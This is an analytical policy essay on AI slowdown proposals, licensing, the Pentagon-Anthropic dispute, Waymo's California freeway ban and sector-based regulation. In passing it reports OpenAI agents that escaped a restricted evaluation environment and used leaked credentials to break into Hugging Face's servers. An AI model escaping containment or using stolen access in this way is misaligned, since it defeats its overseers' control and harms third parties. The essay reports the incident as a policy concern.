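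Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead may sincerely want a slowdown and also stand to gain from it.

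The Trump administration rejected the executives' appeal. Two days after it, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) adds that he considered the warnings exaggerated. Other governments were not much more receptive. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this lack of coordination, though it took a political form, with governments declining to attempt a slowdown rather than failing to enforce one.

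The administration instead offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles Amodei's first step but has no speed limit or legal force, and Amodei called it only "a start".

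Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive in September, with significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most restrictive of these proposals. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. In its headline, Reason argued that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. This points to a practical difficulty, since a ban that covers more precursors requires enforcers to inspect more ordinary systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

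### How much time a slowdown could buy

If only one group of countries slows AI development, it can delay the most advanced AI by no more than the length of its lead, however sharply it slows down. Suppose American companies are three months ahead of rivals who do not slow down, and cut their own pace in half. The rivals catch up after six months. By then the most advanced AI is three months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the delay grows no further because the rivals now set the pace. If the Americans stop completely, the rivals catch up after three months, and the total delay is again three months.

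Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is much longer than the lead that Raschka measured. The United States might be able to delay for longer than that lead suggests, because American companies may have a larger lead in private and their rivals would probably slow down somewhat if they had fewer American advances to copy. Stricter export controls could also slow the rivals, which is one reason to combine them with a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". But without China's agreement, a delay of a year or two would require either a much larger lead than the public evidence shows or much tighter controls.

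The best reply from people who want to slow down is that even a short delay could be very valuable now. When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers very little about alignment. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes that a year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. A delay would also give outside evaluators time to check each model before a company used it to build the next, and give the public time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

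This is the same argument that Kapoor and Narayanan accept for cybersecurity, with researchers in the role of the defenders, and it has the same weakness, which is that time helps only if someone uses it well. Nobody has shown how fast alignment research would progress during a slowdown, and some of that research might depend on more capable models to study. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot easily dismiss the reply by saying that the risks come from deployment, because a developer that uses a new model to build its successor has already deployed it internally, where outsiders can see the least.

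In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the development that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely to prove them wrong. The argument that limits are hard to enforce is weakest here, because these would apply to a few large companies with enormous data centers. Inspectors would still need a way to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, and the limits could not last much longer than the American lead unless rivals abroad accepted them too.

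## Harms attributed to catastrophe-driven policy

Licenses and speed limits on AI would have drawbacks even if governments could enforce them perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would concentrate power, weaken defenders and distract from harms that people already suffer. Some of these effects appeared in 2026, while others are still predictions. Fear of catastrophe did not cause all the effects that appeared, because governments and companies often have other reasons for the same actions.

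### Three criteria for extraordinary intervention

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree and judge it by three criteria:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive policy could address the same risk.
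2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order, and so escapes democratic accountability.

An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three. The more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

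The US licensing system that emerged in 2026 is a good test because it started out mild. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported in June that President Trump had asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and officials gained no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan rank this kind of voluntary testing low on their scale.

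Six weeks later, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

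| Criterion | The June order | The system by October |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Yes | Mostly, though criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks |
| Restricts people not responsible for the harm | Barely, since companies could decline | Yes: developers, and customers who lose access |
| Bypasses normal government | Partly: an executive order, but not a binding one | Yes: no licensing law and no published rules |

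Whether a licensing law meets the second criterion depends on what the license is meant to prevent. A developer is not directly responsible for a crime its model helps someone commit, but it is responsible for what follows if it loses control of its own AI. A licensing law passed by Congress and aimed only at loss of control would therefore meet only the first criterion. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, it would be less extraordinary than the system the administration built without Congress.

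The criteria also leave out the size of the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't explain how much evidence a government needs to justify it when the harm would be irreversible.

### Bomb recipes, encryption and dynamite

An episode from the early years of the internet shows how restrictions can go too far. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any description of bomb-making online. Read literally, this wording could have covered a chemistry lesson. The version that passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

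The government's attempt to control encryption would have done more damage if it had succeeded, because criminals could have looked for the backdoor that officials wanted for themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not turn to extraordinary measures by default. That is reasonable, but the bill on bomb-making instructions better supports careful lawmaking than no restriction, because Congress kept the rule and limited it to people with bad intentions. Bomb-making instructions also do nothing until someone follows them, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

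Kapoor and Narayanan concede that one precedent counts against their argument. Terrorists used dynamite widely after its invention, and their attacks helped drive an expansion of FBI surveillance. Americans accepted the new powers, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not say whether that was right.

The surveillance continued after the bombers were gone, which supports the warning that emergency powers tend to persist. But it also suggests that a government that does little to control a dangerous tool may end up monitoring people instead. The United States now also requires a federal license to make or sell explosives, which affects far fewer people than surveillance does. Supporters of AI licensing could fairly argue that a narrow restriction before an attack is better for liberty than a broad one afterward.

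### Concentration of power

Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses, which would face fewer competitors, and in the officials who grant them, who would gain influence over those companies. In their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the harms that people and organizations cause by using AI for their own ends, along with inequality, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They consider these harms far more important than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology, in which case a policy that worsens them to prevent an AI takeover would do more harm than good.

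So far, the evidence that such policy concentrates power is stronger for the state than for the companies. If the CNBC report is right, the White House can already choose who may use the newest models. But there were already few frontier developers before any licensing, in large part because computing power is expensive. Licensing might make the market more concentrated in the future.

People who fear superintelligence also worry about concentrated power. In the less deadly ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls a superintelligence. If one company could build such a system, an unregulated race would also leave power with very few people, possibly with less public oversight than under licensing. Whether licensing would concentrate power more than leaving AI development unregulated therefore depends on whether AI is a normal technology, which the two sides dispute.

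### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a "concerning" example of government control over AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

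On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

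The Pentagon relied on two different supply-chain laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

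On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the contract dispute. The main legal question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as saying that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for hostile actors who use deception, and that openly enforcing a contract does not fit that description.

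On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, makes a serious argument that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". But the Pentagon could have met that concern by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. It went much further by cutting Anthropic off from every defense contractor, even for unrelated work.

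The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic is a poor example of harm from catastrophe-driven policy, because fear of an AI catastrophe did not motivate it. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, while Anthropic wanted to keep some for safety. The case does show how far officials can go with broad national security powers when they are angry with a company. A licensing office would give such officials another tool, but Hegseth punished Anthropic without a licensing law, so avoiding one offers little protection against this kind of abuse.

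The ruling also worries people who want developers to be more careful. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If so, developers may have an incentive to drop safety limits that officials dislike.

### Lost benefits and weaker defenders

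Restrictions can keep useful tools from people who would use them well. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially concerned about security work. If developers make models useless at finding software flaws, defenders lose that help, while determined attackers can train their own models.

In a small example from 2025, a safeguard in Anthropic's ordinary commercial model caused it to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem by giving it, as a trusted user, a more suitable version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Anthropic had imposed the restriction itself, without a legal requirement to do so.

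The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline would have interrupted the work of any defenders who relied on those models, while Project Glasswing gave a restricted model to defenders first. A restriction's effect on defense depends heavily on who gets an exception, and a small hospital is less likely than a large bank to get one.

Nobody can directly check the broader prediction that restrictions would deprive people of medicines, products and research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they cannot reliably quantify these lost benefits. They raise the same difficulty about the probability of extinction, so they cannot treat the harms of licensing as well established and its benefits as guesswork.

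### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Incumbents can gain from regulation even without influencing the agency, because compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. For example, a $10 million annual license fee is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. A law can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers, at least until cheaper training lets them build dangerous models too.

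Critics often suspect that AI executives talk about catastrophe for commercial reasons, but disagree about what the executives hope to gain. Some think they want strict rules that would keep competitors out. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, instead calls their warnings a misdirection that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and forestalls government oversight. He argues that executives ask for national or global rules, which are hard to get, when they could tighten their own testing at once. If Amodei believes that AI development should slow down, Barrett argues, he should slow his own company.

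Amodei can answer that a company slowing down alone would fall behind. Barrett's point is stronger for measures that would set a company back less, such as better isolation of experimental models from other companies' systems. But self-interest does not make a warning false. Tobacco companies had a commercial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, and nicotine gum makers had one to say that it does, but only medical evidence could show which was right.

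So far there is little evidence of regulatory capture. Large companies have called for regulation and signed the White House accord, but Congress has not passed a licensing law for them to capture. The government's treatment of Anthropic does not look like capture either. The unpublished framework that Conner describes is more worrying, because companies that negotiate with officials in private can shape the rules without their competitors knowing, and the public cannot check whether they have.

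### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Another common complaint is that warnings about extinction distract people from bias, misinformation, job losses and other harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. In September 2026, Sinha wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's public and policy discussions of AI.

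Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated different kinds of harm.

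| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

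Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so the results here are judged significant only after correcting for that number. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, and in Study 1 they also became more worried about immediate harm. Only one result supports the hypothesis that existential risk distracts people from immediate harm. In Study 2, those who read about existential risk gave the impact of immediate harm a lower rating, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce this. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range for the effect of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, which is consistent with at most a small distraction effect. In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

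The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered questions right away. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the claim is false.

Survey participants can worry about extinction and hiring algorithms at once, but legislators and funders must divide limited time and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, notes that survey experiments leave open whether existential risk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research funding already concentrates on what models could do and neglects how criminals actually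 use them.

Testing the institutional version would require comparing budgets and legislation with what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows why this is difficult. Talk of existential risk and investment in AI both rose after the release of ChatGPT, which may have caused both. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after the warnings became prominent, so they had not lost interest in regulating AI. They might still have passed different bills without the warnings.

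Campaigners face a similar choice about where to direct their effort. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, the main harm of warning about extinction may be that it wastes campaigners' own time.

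### Safety features that need more access

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that some safety measures could make AI systems more powerful. For example, a model might read users' private data to judge their requests. They see a similar danger if a developer does not trust its customers to run AI agents safely, and so keeps large teams of agents under its own control instead of letting businesses fit them into their existing organizations. In each case the AI system or its developer gains independence, information or resources, which a misaligned system could misuse.

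This is mostly a prediction. Developers have given AI agents considerable autonomy, but mainly because autonomous agents are useful. According to Sinha, the agents in the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei escaped from a restricted environment during an evaluation and used leaked credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their autonomy was presumably part of what OpenAI was testing, not a safeguard.

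Safeguards also differ in how much access they need. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The version for national security agencies only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects users' secrets better but can't stop harmful activity. A licensing law that required the strongest possible monitoring would push developers toward the commercial design, so it would also need to limit what the monitoring may collect and who may see it.

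## Regulating uses sector by sector

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate what people do with AI than who may build it. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt it when prices move too far, rather than restricting who could write trading software. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments can and must regulate other high-stakes uses of AI as they arise.

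A sector-specific rule has to define which activity triggers it, who must comply, what the regulator can demand and what happens after a failure. These terms differ so much between sectors that the same AI model can be subject to strict rules in a hospital and almost none in an office.

### One model, three uses

US law treats the following products very differently, even if three companies build them on the same general-purpose language model. The first reads hospital records and warns doctors about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second ranks job applicants. The third is an office assistant that drafts emails and summarizes documents.

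| | Sepsis warning | Applicant ranking | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment | An employer uses it to choose among applicants | None specific to the product |
| Who must comply | Mainly the manufacturer | The employer, and possibly the vendor | The seller, as with any product |
| What a regulator can demand | Usually evidence before sale, then reports of serious harm | Records and a justification, once an investigation starts | Little, unless someone suspects deception or another offense |
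| After a failure | Recall, lawsuits | Damages, an order to change the practice | Lawsuits, action over false claims |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sepsis product as a medical device, unless it falls under an exception for some software whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, found that testing before sale is not enough for such products. Its own sepsis tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help a doctor who had not yet noticed the condition. This is good evidence for regulating uses, because nobody could find such an error by inspecting a general-purpose model. The error comes from the way a developer combined a prediction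 method with hospital data.

No agency has to approve the hiring tool. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws on age and disability apply to the employer's decision, whether a person or a program made it. An employer may have to justify a selection method that screens out one group much more often than another, even if nobody intended that. Under a common rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is about 0.67, which is below that threshold.

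Enforcement is weaker than the law suggests. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how it treated everyone else. New York City tries to fix this by requiring yearly bias audits of some hiring tools. The extent of the vendor's responsibility is also unsettled. In 2024 a federal judge let a case against the software company Workday go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

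The office assistant is subject only to general law, including contract law, privacy law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive claims. That is reasonable for drafting emails, but its buyers can change its use without telling anyone. Employment law applies if a manager asks it to rank applicants, because that law covers hiring decisions regardless of the tool used. But if a doctor asks it whether a patient has sepsis, the FDA probably has no role, because its authority depends on the use the maker intended and it does not regulate how doctors practice. The patient has to rely on malpractice law and the hospital's own policies.

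Under European law, by contrast, an organization that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This formally closes the gap, but a hospital may be unable to carry out a manufacturer's duties. None of the US rules in the table covers a developer's use of its own model inside the company.

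### How California took Waymo off the freeways

Driverless cars are the most developed example of use-based regulation for AI. In November 2026, California had to use its powers against the leading company, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. Waymo runs robotaxis in 15 US metropolitan areas and began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company made corrections and began to restore the rides in late July.

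Closed-lane incidents continued after the corrections. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that documents from a later recall list eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the main reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

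The DMV could act this precisely because Waymo needs its permission to operate at all. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the department adopted in April:

- Before deployment, a company tests with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles. It also submits a structured argument, with evidence, that its cars are safe.
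- In operation, it reports collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles traveled. It has to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- When a car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.
- If safety requires it, the DMV can limit the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

The department can go further and take away a company's permits. Cruise, an earlier rival of Waymo, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, as the California State Assembly notes. A second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may charge for driverless rides. In August it approved a Waymo filing under its rules for paid rides (CPUC, 2026).

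Waymo complied and also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority, while continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. It then issued two federal recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One recall was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other involved closed freeway lanes, and by the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. To return in California, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

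### Safer on average, unsafe in a work zone

Waymo could cite good safety figures against the ban. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company also said that the November incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

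Independent research mostly supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a road safety research institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. From crash reports, the researchers identified 64 Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo crashed slightly more often than people, but the sample was small.

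We can't learn much about freeways from either set of figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo did no driverless freeway driving during the IIHS study. The company's own total runs through June 2026, when its public freeway service was only months old and had already stopped once. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers the number of people they can injure. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from old miles may not apply to the current cars.

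The DMV could be right even if the averages are correct. A robotaxi that rarely hits anything but sometimes drives into a road crew's closed lane may be safer than a human driver for its passengers but more dangerous for the crew. The DMV stopped robotaxis where they were failing and let a street service that gives more than half a million rides a week continue. It didn't have to decide whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers to do this.

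Eleven incidents in 40 days, after an earlier round of corrections, are stronger grounds for the order than a single viral video. In July the head of a national association of state highway safety offices, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, had warned against judging these cars by isolated incidents, but these incidents were not isolated. Still, without the number of freeway miles Waymo's cars drove in those weeks, the count doesn't show whether they enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do.

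Nobody had been hurt, so the order was precautionary in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense. Requiring companies to get a permit before they start is also precautionary. A supporter of use-based regulation can accept both. The normal technology program's objection to licensing frontier developers therefore has to be that governments can't yet define safe behavior for a general-purpose model the way they can for a taxi, rather than that licensing or precaution is wrong in itself.

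### What made Waymo governable

Waymo builds the driving software, runs the fleet and holds the permit, so it was clear whom to hold responsible. Its failures happened in public, in front of construction workers, police officers and people with phones. They were easy to recognize, because a car in a closed lane is in the wrong place whatever the reason. The remedy was simple, because the company can keep its whole fleet off freeways by changing its software.

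Social media has almost none of these features. If a teenager who spends hours a day on an app becomes depressed, the cause may be the app, school, family, illness or some mixture of them. Everyone sees a different feed, so outsiders cannot easily check what the company showed to whom. The harm may appear only as a small difference between large groups, which researchers can argue about for years. There is also no permit for a regulator to restrict.

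In an interview in *Harvard Expert* (Farrar 2026), Alexander Pascal, who directs a Harvard research center on the internet and society, argues that governments should not wait for certainty before regulating AI. He thinks social media showed the danger of waiting. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people learn how to regulate a new technology only when it is too late to do much about it.

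Many uses of AI are more like social media than Waymo, in that their harms are harder to see. When a chatbot flatters a lonely user into delusion, it happens in private. A biased hiring tool produces ordinary-looking rejections, and a missed case of sepsis looks like a patient who got worse. Regulators have to make these harms visible by requiring logs, audits or comparisons between groups. Without such requirements, use-based regulation will work best on the harms that people would have noticed anyway.

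### Europe regulates both uses and models

The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt at use-based regulation. It bans some practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, requires transparency for others and adds no rules for the rest. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as hiring. During the negotiations, legislators added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, regardless of use.

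European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates after an amendment that year known as the Digital Omnibus:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans that the amendment added |
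| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The new bans cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

In December 2026, Europe's rules for the model underneath the three imaginary products already apply, while the high-risk rules for the hiring tool are a year away and those for the sepsis warning are even further off. Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred the reverse. The high-risk rules come later mainly because companies need to know what counts as adequate testing or record-keeping, and the act leaves much of this detail to technical standards that are unfinished. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one of the standards by October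 2026. Model providers have no official standards either, but they can follow a code of practice in the meantime.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only delayed them. The slow start counts against the idea that governments can regulate uses more readily than models. There are many more uses than frontier developers, and someone has to work out what "safe" means for each use.

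### Tasks are a better unit than domains

More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that labeling all of insurance, benefits or hiring as high-risk may be a "category error", because risk can vary more between tasks within a domain than between domains. In hiring, for example, one program might convert scanned résumés into text, which carries little risk, while another rejects applicants without human review. If both require the same paperwork, a small employer may give up on the low-risk one.

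The AI Act is less crude than this criticism implies, because it exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task within a listed area, unless they build profiles of people. But the exemption relies heavily on companies to judge their own products, and the line can be hard to draw. A program that summarizes résumés sounds preparatory, but if it mentions a career break in one summary and leaves it out of another, it may determine who gets an interview.

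Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if a law only distinguishes fully automated decisions from all others, companies have no reason to invent better forms of human oversight. Suppose a benefits office lets software approve simple claims, sends doubtful ones to staff and has people recheck a random 5% of the approvals. This is much safer than no oversight, but a rule that counts any unreviewed approval as fully automated would treat the two alike. Waymo's cars also fall between the two categories, since remote staff can help them when they run into trouble.

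Regulating by task is harder than regulating by domain, because an agency can list domains once, while tasks keep changing and an office assistant might do a dozen in an hour. The DMV's order suggests a workable compromise, in which the permit covers the domain of driverless driving, with restrictions on the tasks that a company's cars do badly.

### Keeping the market open

Sector rules do little about the power of the companies that supply every sector. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) draws on the law of railroads and utilities to address that power. Ramzanali divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and thinks policymakers have neglected cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market. They also design chips, build models, and invest in companies that depend on their computing power.

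Ramzanali names three remedies, each more intrusive than the last. Interoperability rules would make it practical for customers to move their data and software to another provider. Non-discrimination rules would stop a cloud company from favoring start-ups it partly owns over their rivals when it allocates scarce computing power, which Ramzanali says already happens. Structural separation would bar a company from owning both the cloud service and the businesses that compete on it. The precedent is the railroads, which around 1900 controlled 90% of the coal market as well as the tracks, until states and then Congress passed laws against discriminatory pricing.

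These tools suit the normal technology program well because they reduce concentration without deciding who may build AI. They could also improve safety modestly, since a hospital that can change suppliers can more easily replace a faulty model. But they can conflict with other defenses. American railroads have to carry dangerous freight, such as chlorine, that they might prefer to refuse. A strict duty to serve everyone could similarly stop a cloud company from dropping a customer it suspects of preparing cyberattacks. The rule would therefore need a security exception, and regulators would have to watch for companies abusing that exception.

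### Where sector rules run short

AI agents work across sectors. An agent asked to deal with a medical debt might read the hospital's bills, argue with the insurer, move money out of savings and apply for a loan. Health, insurance and banking regulators would each see only part of this. If every step is legal but the agent has spent the rent money, no regulator has an obvious reason to investigate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers are a harder case, because they were taking part in an evaluation and not serving any sector. Pascal, who otherwise wants governments to treat AI like other products, makes an exception for autonomous agents and hopes the break-in was a wake-up call.

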